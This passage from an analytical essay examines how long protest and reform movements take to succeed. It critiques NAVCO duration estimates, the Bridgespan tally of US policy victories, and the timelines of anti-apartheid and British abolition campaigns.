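He proposes two reasons for the decline, and the first is falling participation. Nonviolent movements can rarely pay people to stay or punish them for leaving, so turnout depends on whether people think the campaign can win. They judge this partly by how many others they expect to join, as in threshold models of protest, and partly by the campaign's record. After five years, that record is mainly one of not having won, and the harm from arrests and lost income has built up. In Williamson's data, the chance that a nonviolent campaign had more than 100,000 participants fell by about 2.8 percentage points each year.

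The other reason is that soldiers and police become less likely to defect. Someone who refuses orders may lose everything if the government survives, while someone who obeys may be prosecuted if it falls, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Early in an uprising nobody knows, but every time the troops confront a crowd and obey, they learn that their colleagues will probably obey too. Defections occurred in 47% of all the nonviolent campaigns, but among the longer ones that had none in their first year, only 22% had any later.

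This account is plausible, but the same decline could appear without any campaign losing strength. Suppose half of all campaigns face fragile governments and have a 40% chance of winning each year, while the other half face solid governments and have a 10% chance. The success rate in the first year is 25%. By the tenth year, nearly all the campaigns against fragile governments have won, and the rate among those still going is about 11%. This decline is very close to Williamson's curve. His evidence on defections does not rule this explanation out, because campaigns that split the security forces tend to win and leave the sample, so older campaigns would show fewer defections anyway.

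The estimated decline also depends heavily on two campaigns, the Palestinian one from 1973 and the West Papuan one from 1964. They are the only nonviolent campaigns in the data that lasted more than twenty years. Both count as failures, and together they account for more than a fifth of all nonviolent campaign-years. When Williamson removed them, the estimated decline shrank by more than a third and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. He still found a clear nonviolent advantage only in the early years, but with so few long nonviolent campaigns, a real advantage after year eight could easily go undetected.

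If Kalin and colleagues' figures are survival estimates, they raise another doubt. The nonviolent success rate would have fallen from 30% in the first year to about 16% a year over the next two, and the violent rate from 9% to about 2%. The violent decline does not look like the nearly constant chance Williamson describes, and the nonviolent advantage would have grown proportionally.

Williamson was more concerned that activists might choose nonviolence where a government is already about to fall, which would make the method look more effective than it is. He therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by influencing the choice of method. His instrument was a country's fertility rate, a rough measure of inequality between women and men. Where women can take part in politics more equally, a nonviolent campaign has more people to recruit, and social norms may also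 favour peaceful methods. High fertility did predict fewer nonviolent campaigns.

It is much harder to show that fertility affects the outcome only through nonviolence. High fertility goes along with poverty and weak democracy, which could themselves affect whether a government falls. Williamson controlled for income, democracy, population and campaign size, but no set of controls can rule out every other explanation. With the instrument, nonviolent campaigns won about a third of the time in their first year, and their chances then fell by about 2.5 percentage points a year. The early advantage was statistically clear but the decline was not, so the results give reasonable support to the idea that nonviolence helps at first and weaker support to the idea that its advantage fades.

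*With age comes wisdom* (2026) uses NAVCO 2.1 to study campaigns whose participants came from diverse groups. These campaigns made more intermediate progress, but they also had more internal conflict, which lowered their chance of final success. The two effects typically offset each other. In campaigns that had lasted several years, diversity caused less conflict and brought more benefit, which the paper attributes partly to growing trust and partly to the filtering out of some participants. Some of the difference may also arise because the older campaigns exclude coalitions that fell apart early.

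### South Africa: 10, 42 or 82 years

NAVCO 2.0 divides the nonviolent struggle against apartheid into a failed campaign from 1952 to 1961 and a successful one from 1984 to 1994. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) starts the successful campaign in 1983. All the counts below end in 1994, when South Africans of every race could vote in a national election for the first time and the African National Congress (ANC) came to power.

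| Start date | Years to 1994 | What the count measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1912, founding of the ANC | 82 | Organised national opposition to white rule |
| 1948, election of the National Party | 46 | The life of apartheid as government policy |
| 1952, first mass disobedience | 42 | Resistance since the turn to mass action |
| 1984, start of NAVCO's later campaign | 10 | The final period of sustained mass protest |

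For its first four decades, the ANC relied mostly on lobbying and institutional channels and achieved little. NAVCO does not start timing the campaign from any of this activity. The ANC turned to mass action on 6 April 1952, the 300th anniversary of the arrival of the Dutch. The Nonviolence Project's *Uncovering Apartheid* (2023) describes how the ANC and the South African Indian Congress called a boycott of the celebrations, with rallies in several cities.

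In the Defiance Campaign that followed, volunteers broke curfews and segregation rules, then chose prison over fines in the hope of overwhelming the system. The government responded with mass arrests, and the ANC called off the protests in 1953. The Global Nonviolent Action Database lists these protests as a separate campaign, while NAVCO counts them as the start of a nine-year campaign because boycotts and strikes continued through the decade. In 1960, police killed nearly 70 people at Sharpeville and the government banned the ANC. The ANC formed an armed wing in 1961, the year this first campaign ends in NAVCO.

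The early campaign fits Williamson's theory well. Participation stayed between 10,000 and 100,000 and did not grow, and the security forces remained loyal. He acknowledges that the later campaign does not fit. It is one of only four campaigns, presumably all nonviolent, that he counts as winning after more than ten years. Its membership rose over time, and it won without any defections from the security forces.

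Williamson suggests that the later campaign benefited from international sanctions, a larger and wiser ANC, and a bargaining position strengthened by decades of guerrilla resistance. The ANC's experience and much of its armed struggle predate 1984, so a ten-year count includes their effects but not the time they took. Scholars disagree about how much the armed struggle contributed. Chenoweth and Schock found that it both helped and hurt the later campaign, and concluded that large nonviolent campaigns often win despite armed allies, but seldom because of them.

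The 82-year count has the opposite fault, because the ANC could not have been campaigning against apartheid in 1912, 36 years before the National Party took office, although it was already opposing white domination. Still, it is the count most like the 72 years from Seneca Falls, because both start with early public organising. A survival analysis based on NAVCO 2.0 would include a nine-year failure and a ten-year success, as though they were separate attempts, instead of either the 82-year or the 42-year count.

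### What the short durations say about reform movements

The short durations in NAVCO mostly cover the final phase of a struggle, when large crowds are already in the street. The most comparable suffrage figure is probably the four years counted from 1916, after the major organisations had united. Comparing NAVCO's three years with the full 72 years for suffrage would make reform look far slower than revolution, mainly because the two counts start at different stages.

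Removing a leader also differs from changing a law. A leader can resign in a single act, as Fujimori did by fax, but a law has to get through committees and votes and then be put into effect. Defections by soldiers can bring down a dictator but have little bearing on whether a legislature passes a factory act, so one of Williamson's two reasons for expecting a campaign's chances to fade doesn't apply to reform movements. Their participants may well lose heart too, but a reform movement can also keep going with a small membership, lobbying and lawsuits, none of which would keep it in NAVCO.

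The cutoff for counting a success also varies. NAVCO allows one year from the peak of a campaign, while Gamson allowed fifteen years from the end of a challenge. A law passed five years after the last big march could therefore count as a success under Gamson's rule and a failure under NAVCO's. The difference hardly matters for governments that fall during a protest, but it could change the success rate for reforms a great deal.

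Chenoweth and Kang (2026), in *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project*, assembled a newer dataset of 2,734 episodes of protest and rebellion from 1955 to 2018, with both reformist and maximalist goals. They write that most mass movements seek reform, so the best-known duration studies have measured the less common, maximalist kind. Because the dataset has dates and outcomes for both, researchers could use it to compare how long each kind takes under one set of rules. However, an episode must last more than a week and involve at least 1,000 people, so the dataset would not count the decades the ANC spent lobbying.

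## Tallies of successful American reforms

In *Betting on the Tortoise*, Foster, Solomon and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how long campaigns take when they work through lawsuits, ballot measures and lobbying in state capitals. Protest datasets miss these slower campaigns. They examined ten major national policy victories, some progressive and some conservative, and found that on average each followed at least 40 smaller wins over about 25 years of structured work.

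The study, written mainly for philanthropists, is a joint project of the Bridgespan Group, a nonprofit that advises donors and social change organisations, and Civitas Public Affairs Group, which designs advocacy campaigns. The authors urge funders to give long-term support to "intermediary" organisations, which turn scattered state and local efforts into a national strategy. One of them, Marc Solomon, was national campaign director of Freedom to Marry, an intermediary whose campaign is among the ten. This doesn't make the dates wrong, but the authors start most of their counts with an organisation of the kind they want donors to fund, and the average depends heavily on that choice.

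### Rebuilding the average

The 25-year figure comes from a chart that gives each reform an example of an intermediary and an example of a federal victory.

| Reform | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's suffrage | 1890, National American Woman Suffrage Association | 1920, Nineteenth Amendment | 30 |
| Abortion legalisation | 1955, Planned Parenthood and NARAL | 1973, *Roe v. Wade* | 18 |
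| Same-sex marriage | 2003, Freedom to Marry | 2015, *Obergefell v. Hodges* | 12 |
| Sentencing reform | 2007, Alliance for Safety and Justice, Right on Crime | 2018, First Step Act | 11 |
| Marijuana legalisation | 1970, National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) | 2022, presidential support for federal decriminalisation | 52 |
| Abortion restriction | 1974, National Right to Life Committee | 2022, *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* | 48 |
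| Social Security | 1930, Share Our Wealth movement | 1950, Social Security Act amendments | 20 |
| Environmental protection | 1951, Nature Conservancy and Sierra Club | 1972, Clean Water Act | 21 |
| Disability rights | 1974, American Coalition of Citizens with Disabilities | 1990, Americans with Disabilities Act | 16 |
| Gun rights | 1977, National Rifle Association (NRA) | 2008, *District of Columbia v. Heller* | 31 |

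The mean interval is 25.9 years, which is consistent with the study's "about 25 years", though the press release from the Bridgespan Group (2024) gives 25 to 30. The median is 20.5 years. The mean is higher because two long campaigns, marijuana and abortion restriction, account for 100 of the 259 total years. The other eight reforms average just under 20.

Opposing sides of the same conflict won two of the ten victories. In *Dobbs*, the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. A tally made in 2021 would have included the 18-year campaign that won *Roe* but left out the campaign against it, which by then had gone 47 years without overturning the decision.

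### Where the counts start

Foster and colleagues give two durations for same-sex marriage. Their chart shows 12 years, counted from the founding of Freedom to Marry. Their text describes 22 years of "disciplined work", counted from a 1993 ruling by Hawaii's supreme court that let a suit by same-sex couples proceed. The 22-year figure is closer to the age of the campaign, but it still leaves out the earlier gay rights movement.

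The start date for sentencing reform is harder to explain. The chart uses 2007, but the article says Lenore Anderson launched the Alliance for Safety and Justice after winning a California ballot measure in 2014. The 2007 date probably marks the start of a run of state reforms, since the authors count at least 35 states that reformed or repealed mandatory minimum sentences between 2007 and 2018. They also write that a reform movement began to emerge in the late 1990s, and counting from then would give about 20 years instead of 11. A companion timeline, the Bridgespan Group's *Setbacks and Progress* (2024), shows reform picking up in the early 2000s.

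Gun rights has the widest range of possible start dates. One is 1977, when members revolted at the NRA's annual meeting in Cincinnati. *Cincinnati '77* (2019), in the NRA magazine American Rifleman, describes how about 1,100 voting members stayed into the early hours to replace leaders who were more interested in shooting competitions and environmentalism than in politics. Counting from the NRA's founding in 1871 would give 137 years, but that is a poor start date because the early association wasn't fighting gun laws. *NRA ILA Was Founded for You*, in another NRA magazine, America's 1st Freedom, explains that it promoted marksmanship at a time when there were hardly any such laws to oppose.

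In *How Long Has the NRA Been Fighting Gun Control?*, the historian Patrick Charles makes a better case for an early start. He traces the movement against gun control to New York's Sullivan Law of 1911, which required a permit to buy a handgun. A small shooting organisation and the editors of sporting magazines campaigned against similar laws elsewhere, and the NRA took over the movement in 1932. *Heller* came 97 years after the Sullivan Law and 76 years after the NRA took over.

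Those longer counts are also flawed, because the early movement mostly tried to stop or soften new restrictions, and it often succeeded. For example, the NRA influenced the wording of the federal firearms acts of 1934 and 1938. *Heller*, in which the Supreme Court recognised an individual right to own a gun, achieved a different goal. The 31-year count is defensible for the modern NRA's campaign but much too short for the gun rights movement as a whole.

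### Where the counts end

The marijuana count ends with a president's support for changing the law. This presumably refers to October 2022, when Biden (2022), in *Statement on Marijuana Reform*, announced pardons and said that nobody should be in jail just for using or possessing the drug. PolitiFact noted at the time that his actions did not fully decriminalise it.

Federal law has loosened since then, but it still stops short of legalisation. In April 2026, the Justice Department (2026) moved approved medicines containing marijuana, and products covered by state medical licences, into a less restrictive category of controlled drugs. It also scheduled a hearing on whether to reclassify marijuana more broadly. The Drug Enforcement Administration had filed its final brief in that hearing by early November, according to Angell (2026). Even if the reformers win the hearing, marijuana will remain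 a controlled drug. Measured by full federal legalisation, NORML's campaign has lasted 56 years and has not yet succeeded, so it is a censored case rather than a 52-year success.

Social Security has the opposite problem, because the study ends its count long after the main law passed. President Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act on 14 August 1935, according to Roosevelt House, and the 1950 amendments extended an existing programme. The start date of 1930 also looks wrong. Huey Long, a Louisiana politician, won election to the US Senate that year, but he launched Share Our Wealth in February 1934, about a year and a half before the act.

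Share Our Wealth also probably did not win what it asked for. The Social Security Administration's *Pre-Social Security Period* describes a plan to guarantee every family $5,000 a year, limit private fortunes to $50 million, and provide pensions to people over 60. Congress enacted much more modest pensions. Long was assassinated in September 1935, so he and his movement are an odd choice of intermediary for a victory in 1950.

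### How far the average moves

The table below changes one entry at a time and then combines some of the changes. The Social Security count is rounded to one year because the chart uses whole calendar years.

| Change | Years for that entry | Mean of all entries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.9 | 20.5 |
| Suffrage from Seneca Falls, 1848 | 72 instead of 30 | 30.1 | 20.5 |
| Gun rights from the Sullivan Law, 1911 | 97 instead of 31 | 32.5 | 20.5 |
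| Same-sex marriage from the Hawaii ruling, 1993 | 22 instead of 12 | 26.9 | 21.5 |
| Social Security from 1934 to 1935 | 1 instead of 20 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| Marijuana left out as unfinished | None instead of 52 | 23.0 | 20 |
| The three earlier start dates together | – | 37.7 | 21.5 |
| The Social Security and marijuana changes together | – | 20.9 | 18 |

The mean ranges from about 21 to 38 years depending on which plausible dates are used. The median barely changes, partly because the largest date changes lengthen counts that were already above it. Including marijuana as a censored case would also leave the median at about 20 years. "About 20 years from the rise of a national organisation to a federal win" is therefore a more reliable summary of the chart than "25 years", though neither figure measures the age of the underlying movement.

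In an earlier Bridgespan tally, *Audacious Philanthropy*, Ditkoff and Grindle found that nearly 90% of 15 successful social initiatives had taken more than 20 years, with a median of about 45. In the 2024 chart, only half took more than 20. The two lists share same-sex marriage but little else, since the earlier one includes polio eradication, CPR training and *Sesame Street*. Many of the earlier list's endpoints are also widespread use rather than the passage of a law, and getting most American children into car seats, for example, takes longer than passing a law that requires them. Ditkoff and Grindle acknowledge that causality in such cases is impossible to prove, which applies equally to the newer study.

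### Bloomberg's count of states

Alex Tribou and Keith Collins of Bloomberg avoided the problem of founding dates by counting states. *Visualizing the Pace of Social Change* (New, 2015) describes their 2015 graphic, which compared interracial marriage, Prohibition, women's suffrage, abortion, same-sex marriage and recreational marijuana. The height of each line is the number of states that had lifted a ban or, for Prohibition, imposed one.

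FlowingData's *Quick change of mind on social issues* (2015) notes that the lines tend to rise slowly and then jump just before federal action. Visualising Data's *Bloomberg visualisation tracks America’s big issues* describes an apparent tipping point at around two-thirds of the states, but in only three or possibly four of the six cases. A separate part of the graphic shows how long federal action took after a trigger brought the issue to national attention.

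Both methods start the count much later than a founding date would. NORML was founded in 1970, but no state legalised recreational marijuana until Colorado and Washington did in 2012, so a count of states leaves out the campaign's first 42 years. Counting from a trigger shortens the time further and relies on hindsight, because a court ruling that other states didn't follow would probably not be charted as a trigger.

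The number of states that have adopted a reform is also a rough guide to how fast people change their minds. When 35 states permitted same-sex marriage, the Maryland Attorney General reported that only 11 had adopted it by legislation or popular vote. The other 24 had needed action by state or federal courts. Where a federal court ordered the change, the count rose because of federal action, so the increase was not an independent sign that federal action was coming.

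Tribou and Collins expected marijuana legalization to follow the same pattern of rapid adoption. Recreational use was then legal in four states, according to Government Technology's *How fast do Americans change their minds on social issues?*. Castro (2026) reports in *Where is marijuana legal?* that the total had reached 24 states and Washington, D.C., by November 2026. That is fewer than two new states a year, whereas same-sex marriage went from one state to 37 in under twelve years. Pennsylvania may soon legalize recreational use too, now that Democrats there have won control of both legislative chambers and the governor's office. Still, at the average pace since 2015, legalization would not reach two-thirds of the states until about 2032.

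### What a list of winners can support

These tallies are reasonable evidence about how long victories took. By Bridgespan's dating, none of the ten reforms took less than 11 years, and the typical one needed about two decades of organised national work. Even with the Social Security entry in doubt, that is sobering for a donor who expects to change federal law within a three-year grant.

Six of the ten reforms took 25 years or less, but a new movement's chance of winning within 25 years may be much lower than 60%, because the chart includes only reforms that succeeded. The chart would look the same whether the ten winners came from a pool of 20 similar movements or 100. If the rest never won, the chance of winning within 25 years was 30% in a pool of 20 and 6% in a pool of 100.

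The study also discusses the Fight for $15, which had not yet won a federal victory. The campaign began in 2012, when 200 fast-food workers in New York City walked off the job to demand union rights and $15 an hour. By 2024, 14 states and the District of Columbia had reached that wage or were on their way to it, but the federal minimum was still $7.25. *Policy Incrementalism and How Philanthropy's Support Can Turn Small Sustained Steps* (2024), the study's web summary, lists the campaign among the movements studied. The chart of ten movements omits it, presumably because it had no federal victory to end the count of years, although the chart includes marijuana legalisation, which had no federal law either.

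The average of 40 smaller wins has the same limitation. Foster and colleagues count 88 smaller wins and at least 23 major setbacks for same-sex marriage, and treat such wins as steps toward national victory. But movements that fail nationally can also have smaller wins. Supporters of the Equal Rights Amendment, for example, won ratification in 35 states but needed 38 by the 1982 deadline.

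## British abolition, 1787 to 1838

The British campaign against slavery also won a smaller victory long before its main one. Parliament banned the slave trade, the shipping of captives from Africa, in 1807, but did not abolish slavery itself in most British colonies until 1833. Most of the people freed by the 1833 act had to keep working for their former owners until 1838. Counting from May 1787, when twelve men formed a committee in London, the campaign took 20 years to get the trade banned, 46 to win the emancipation act and 51 to end the forced labour that followed.

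### Four possible start dates

The 1787 committee is the usual starting point because it was the first body set up to run a national campaign, but two earlier events could also mark the start. Recovered Histories' *Anti-Slavery Movement* describes the first petition to Parliament against the slave trade, which 300 Quakers presented in 1783. Some of them later helped to found the committee. The Sentience Institute, which studies past movements for lessons about animal farming, starts its chronology in 1772 with the Somerset case, in which Lord Mansfield ruled that an owner could not force James Somerset, an enslaved man, to leave England.

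| Start date | Years to the 1807 act | Years to the 1833 act | Years to the end of apprenticeship, 1838 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1772, Somerset case | 35 | 61 | 66 |
| 1783, Quaker petition | 24 | 50 | 55 |
| 1787, London committee | 20 | 46 | 51 |
| 1823, Anti-Slavery Society | – | 10 | 15 |

The Somerset count is the weakest, since one lawsuit is not a campaign and the ruling did not apply in the colonies. The case for starting the emancipation count in 1823 is stronger, because the 1787 committee did not ask for emancipation. *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery* (Jones, 1998) quotes the committee's report of August 1788, which stated that abolishing slavery "never formed any part of the plan of this society". The 46 years from 1787 to the 1833 act therefore cover two campaigns with different demands. Combining them is defensible because some of the same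 people led both, but the total overstates how long campaigners asked Parliament for emancipation.

### The petitions of 1788 and 1792

The London committee at first relied on a network of trusted correspondents, many of them Quakers. Abolitionists in Manchester had fewer contacts, so they advertised in newspapers around the country and wrote to the mayors of the main towns asking for petitions. In 1788 the Commons received more than a hundred petitions against the trade, from 93 towns, boroughs and counties.

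This put the slave trade on the political agenda, but the official response reduced the pressure for change. In February 1788 the government ordered an inquiry by the Privy Council, the monarch's advisers, and the abolition committee stopped encouraging petitions and began looking for witnesses. Parliament did limit how many captives a ship could carry. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in the Commons, did not get a vote on ending the trade until April 1791, and he lost by 163 to 88.

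The second petition drive was much larger. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with perhaps 390,000 signatures, an estimate that Jones considers slightly high. According to the National Library of Scotland, 185 of the petitions came from Scotland, which had sent few in 1788. Campaigners also asked households to give up West Indian sugar, and Thomas Clarkson, the committee's travelling organiser, estimated that 300,000 people had done so.

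On 2 April 1792 Wilberforce again moved to end the slave trade. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, proposed adding the word "gradually". The Commons accepted his amendment by 193 to 125 and passed the amended motion by 230 to 85. Later that month it chose 1 January 1796 as the date for the trade to end. The House of Lords then voted by 63 to 36 to hear evidence for itself, sat for six days and let the matter lapse.

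Dundas's amendment is still controversial. On a plaque approved in 2021, Edinburgh's council blamed him for the enslavement of more than half a million Africans, roughly the number British ships carried between 1793 and the end of the trade. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, calls him a "great delayer" and shows that he was negotiating with West Indian planters within days of the vote. McCarthy (2022), in *Bad History*, replies that the Lords, the king and the coming war would have stopped abolition even without him.

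McCarthy has the better case on timing. Wilberforce thought no bill could have passed the Lords in 1792, and Mullen accepts that the Lords blocked abolition that year. Stephen Fuller, Jamaica's agent in London, even believed the opponents of abolition would have won in the Commons if Dundas had not offered a compromise. Mullen's evidence about what Dundas wanted is harder to dismiss. In 1794 Dundas told Wilberforce that he had used all his influence to keep the question from coming up, at least during the war. Some historians think a better parliamentary manager than Wilberforce could have won over the moderates and ended the slave trade by 1793, but that manager would still have had to get a bill through the Lords.

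### War, revolution and the four-vote defeat

In August 1791 enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, began a revolution. France executed its king in January 1793 and declared war on Britain on 1 February. Defenders of the slave trade could now warn that abolition would spread revolt to the British islands and help the enemy.

The war also made the movement's popularity work against it. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* notes that mass support could frighten the government, because working people in the manufacturing towns were organising politically at the same time. Hundreds of thousands of signatures seemed more threatening to ministers once a revolution was under way in France. In August 1793 the London committee shelved a plan to revive the sugar boycott, and Jones writes that by then "the cause had died".

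The state also benefited from the trade. Customs revenue from the Caribbean helped pay for the war, and the British army bought about 13,400 enslaved people for its West India regiments between 1795 and 1808. The trade grew while Parliament was debating how to end it. Royal Museums Greenwich counts about 1,340 slaving voyages from British ports between 1791 and 1800, carrying nearly 400,000 Africans.

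Wilberforce kept bringing abolition back to Parliament. In 1794 the Commons passed a narrower bill against supplying enslaved people to foreign colonies, which the Lords postponed. He lost a vote in 1795 by 78 to 61. In 1796 his bill to abolish the slave trade entirely passed its second reading by 64 to 31, but it fell at the third reading on 15 March by 74 to 70, with some of his supporters absent. Mullen suspects Dundas of mobilising Scottish votes, but McCarthy points out that only 12 Scottish MPs voted against the bill, while one voted for it and 31 did not vote.

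The Lords had refused even the much weaker bill of 1794, so the absence of a handful of MPs probably didn't keep the trade going for another eleven years, even though the margin was only four votes.

### How the Slave Trade Act passed

By 1804 the revolution in Saint-Domingue was helping the abolitionists. France had failed to retake the colony, which became independent that year, so France was no longer a rival that could profit if Britain gave up the slave trade. The Commons approved abolition in 1804, but the Lords postponed it. In 1805 it failed in the Commons because Irish members changed sides and some abolitionists, sure of winning, stayed away.

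The campaigners then tried a less direct route. In August 1805 Wilberforce persuaded William Pitt, the prime minister, to issue a royal order restricting the slave trade with captured foreign colonies. The Foreign Slave Trade Act of 1806 stopped British ships from supplying other foreign colonies. It was hard to argue in wartime for selling labourers to the enemy, and the planters' allies realised too late how much of the trade was at stake, which Jones estimates at about two-thirds. The bill passed its third reading in the Commons by 35 votes to 13.

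After Pitt's death, Lord Grenville became prime minister and introduced a bill to end the rest of the trade. He introduced it in the Lords, where earlier bills had failed. The Lords passed it by 100 to 36 and the Commons by 283 to 16, and it received royal assent on 25 March 1807.

Very little public campaigning accompanied these votes. The London committee had decided against public meetings and asked supporters to write to their MPs as individuals, so that the letters would not look organised. Candidates in some places did face questions about the trade at the 1806 election. The great petition drive had come fifteen years earlier, in 1792, and a study of protest in the year or two before the act would find hardly any. Under NAVCO's rule, which counts only gains made within a year of a campaign's peak, the 1792 campaign would count as a failure.

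McCarthy dates the end of the legal trade to 1 May 1807, while Michael Taylor, a historian of the planters' lobby, says the act came into force on 1 January 1808. Enforcement took longer. An edition of Clarkson's *The History of the Rise* explains that a smuggler made a large profit even if he completed only one voyage in three or four.

### From the trade to slavery itself

The 1807 act left more than 700,000 people enslaved in the British West Indies. Taylor (2020), in *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33*, describes the movement as moribund for much of the next fifteen years. The one large exception came in 1814, when abolitionists raised 861 petitions with about 755,000 signatures within weeks of a peace treaty that allowed France to continue its slave trade for five more years.

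That was nearly twice the estimated total for 1792, but the demand would have cost British traders nothing. In Liverpool, former slave traders petitioned alongside abolitionists, so the size of a petition is a poor guide to how much its signatories would give up for the cause.

In January 1823 abolitionists founded the London Society for the Mitigation and Gradual Abolition of Slavery, usually known as the Anti-Slavery Society. That May the MP Thomas Fowell Buxton proposed gradual emancipation. George Canning, the foreign secretary, replaced his motion with resolutions that promised better treatment of enslaved people. Taylor calls these resolutions meaningless. Arnott's *Examining the Interest* describes an uprising that August in Demerara, a British sugar colony in South America. Quamina Gladstone and his son Jack led enslaved people who believed that Parliament had voted to free them and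 that the colonists were hiding the news. The colonists crushed the uprising with executions and torture.

Little changed for the next seven years. The planters and their allies, known as the West India interest, had dozens of MPs and the support of leading ministers. The government's chief whip, William Holmes, was the agent for Demerara. The abolitionists' prospects improved only after the governing Tories split in 1829 over letting Catholics sit in Parliament. The Whigs, who were friendlier to emancipation, took office in late 1830.

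By then many campaigners had given up on gradual reform, because the slaveholder-controlled colonial assemblies it depended on had no intention of carrying it out. Much of the pressure for faster change came from Nonconformists (Protestants outside the Church of England), whose congregations sent 2,200 of the roughly 2,600 petitions presented in November and December 1830. In 1831 a group around George Stephen set up the Agency Committee, which sent paid lecturers around the country to argue for immediate emancipation. Stephen later recalled that the number of affiliated local societies rose from 200 to 1,200 in a year. He was not a neutral witness, but Jones thinks the figure is plausible.

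### Jamaica, the Reform Act and emancipation

Just after Christmas 1831, about 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rose against the colonists. Many thought, as the rebels in Demerara had, that Britain had already granted their freedom. Fourteen white people and 540 enslaved people died. White Jamaicans blamed the Baptist and Methodist missionaries, put some on trial and destroyed their chapels. Missionaries then returned to Britain and described all this to large religious audiences.

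In Taylor's account, the rising convinced ministers that they might lose the Caribbean to civil war if slavery continued. Its timing mattered a great deal. The Demerara rising of 1823 had brought emancipation no closer, but by 1832 a friendlier government was in office and a national network was ready to use the news.

The campaign for parliamentary reform at first held emancipation back and later helped it. Early in 1832 two leading abolitionists, James Cropper and Joseph Sturge, advised the Anti-Slavery Society to do nothing that might endanger the Reform Bill, and the society suspended its agitation for a time. An anti-slavery society in Staffordshire decided against petitioning that session because people were preoccupied with reform.

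The Reform Act of 1832 gave more men the vote and took away all the seats of 56 small boroughs. Many of these were "rotten boroughs", with so few voters that a patron could choose the MP. The West India interest lost dozens of allies as a result. At the election that winter, Stephen and his colleagues got hundreds of candidates to pledge support for emancipation. The Commons that met in 1833 was the first with a majority for abolishing slavery, and it also passed that year's Factory Act.

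The 1832 general election was the first since the Reform Act, the Jamaican rising and the start of the Agency Committee's work, so its result can't show how much each contributed to emancipation. The best evidence for the Reform Act's importance is that abolitionists had asked candidates for pledges in 1830, under the old system, without getting a majority. But the House of Lords, which the act did not reform, also let emancipation through in 1833, so something besides the electoral system had changed. The act probably brought emancipation forward, though it's hard to say by how many years. If it was essential, abolitionists could not have won before 1832 however many petitions they sent, because the movement for parliamentary reform had to succeed first.

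Large numbers of petitions arrived again in 1833. Groups other than religious congregations sent more than 2,800. Wesleyan Methodists alone supplied 229,426 signatures, equal to about 95% of their membership, though Jones suspects that some people signed more than once. Many chapel petitions were tiny, averaging about 80 names in the Staffordshire Potteries, so a count of petitions exaggerates how many people signed.

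The Slavery Abolition Act became law in August 1833. It gave slaveholders £20 million in compensation, roughly 40% of the government's yearly spending, and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Jamaica's planters had been demanding compensation since 1788, when the debate was only about ending the slave trade, and Pitt had struck it out of the 1792 proposals. A large offer might have weakened the opposition sooner, but probably no government would have made one during the war with France.

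Slavery legally ended on 1 August 1834, 47 years after 1787. But in most of the colonies, enslaved people over six became "apprentices" who still had to work most of the week for their former owners without pay. Field workers were due to serve until 1840. After a new campaign in Britain, colonial legislatures ended the system for everyone on 1 August 1838. That is the better end date for measuring when enslaved people could leave a plantation, and it makes the count 51 years.

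### Could emancipation have come sooner?

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that the West Indian economy had been declining since the American Revolution. On his account, Britain abolished the slave trade and then slavery once they were no longer worth defending, and the abolitionists were a minor force. If he was right, better campaigning could have done little to win abolition earlier, while the planters were still rich.

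Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) rejected the economic part of Williams's argument. It argued that British slavery was at the height of its potential in 1807, and that public mobilisation forced the country to act against its own economic interest, a self-inflicted harm that Drescher called "econocide". Most historians now accept that the decline came after 1807, and the 1790s were a boom decade for sugar. A review essay in The New York Review of Books concluded that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's argument.

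Economic motives may still have mattered, because politicians act on what they believe. In February 1807, according to Hansard's *Slave trade abolition bill*, Grenville told the Lords that continuing the trade would ruin Britain's planters. An exchange in The New York Review of Books (1995) raised the possibility that people voted for abolition because they expected it to cost them nothing, even if they were wrong. Grenville may have been saying what he thought reluctant peers wanted to hear, but his choice of an economic argument is significant.

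If Drescher is right, the economy did not determine when Britain abolished the slave trade, and abolition could in principle have come earlier. The most plausible earlier date is 1792, when public pressure peaked, but that pressure failed, and the 1807 act passed with little visible public pressure. Drescher has argued elsewhere that popular support was important in 1806 and 1807 too, but Jones, who went through the London committee's minutes, thinks he overstates it. The petitions of 1788 and 1792 may well have made the trade hard to defend in public, but they did not determine when it ended. Drescher's emphasis on popular support fits 1833 much better, when the petitions, the pledges and the vote came close together.

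Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) is about why the movement began. Many Britons had disliked slavery for decades without organising against it, and a count from 1787 leaves out those years. Brown argues that the American Revolution threw Britain's moral standing into doubt, which gave several groups a reason to take up the cause. On this view, the start date was partly an accident of imperial politics. Without the American war, the campaign might have begun later, and it would have faced the slaveholders of Virginia and the Carolinas as well as those of Jamaica.

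Taylor's *The interest* attributes the delay in emancipation after 1807 to organised resistance. The book's catalogue summary lists Canning, Robert Peel, *The Times* and *The Spectator* among the lobby's supporters. Taylor's account implies that emancipation could have come sooner if the planters had been weaker in Parliament, because the demand already existed in 1823. It also implies that victory in 1833 was far from inevitable. The Tories split over Catholic rights, an issue unrelated to slavery, and if they had stayed united the abolitionists might have waited much longer than 46 years.

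## Factory and labour law in Britain and the United States

In 1833 Parliament passed the first British factory law with paid inspectors. The factory system had begun 62 years earlier, in 1771, when Richard Arkwright opened a water-powered cotton mill at Cromford, in Derbyshire, that other owners copied. The organised campaign for a law had begun only three years earlier, in October 1830, when Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire land agent, attacked conditions in the Bradford mills in a letter to the Leeds Mercury. American workers waited much longer, whether counted from the start of the factory system or from the start of organised campaigning, partly because courts struck down laws that legislatures had passed.

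### The British acts from 1802 to 1833

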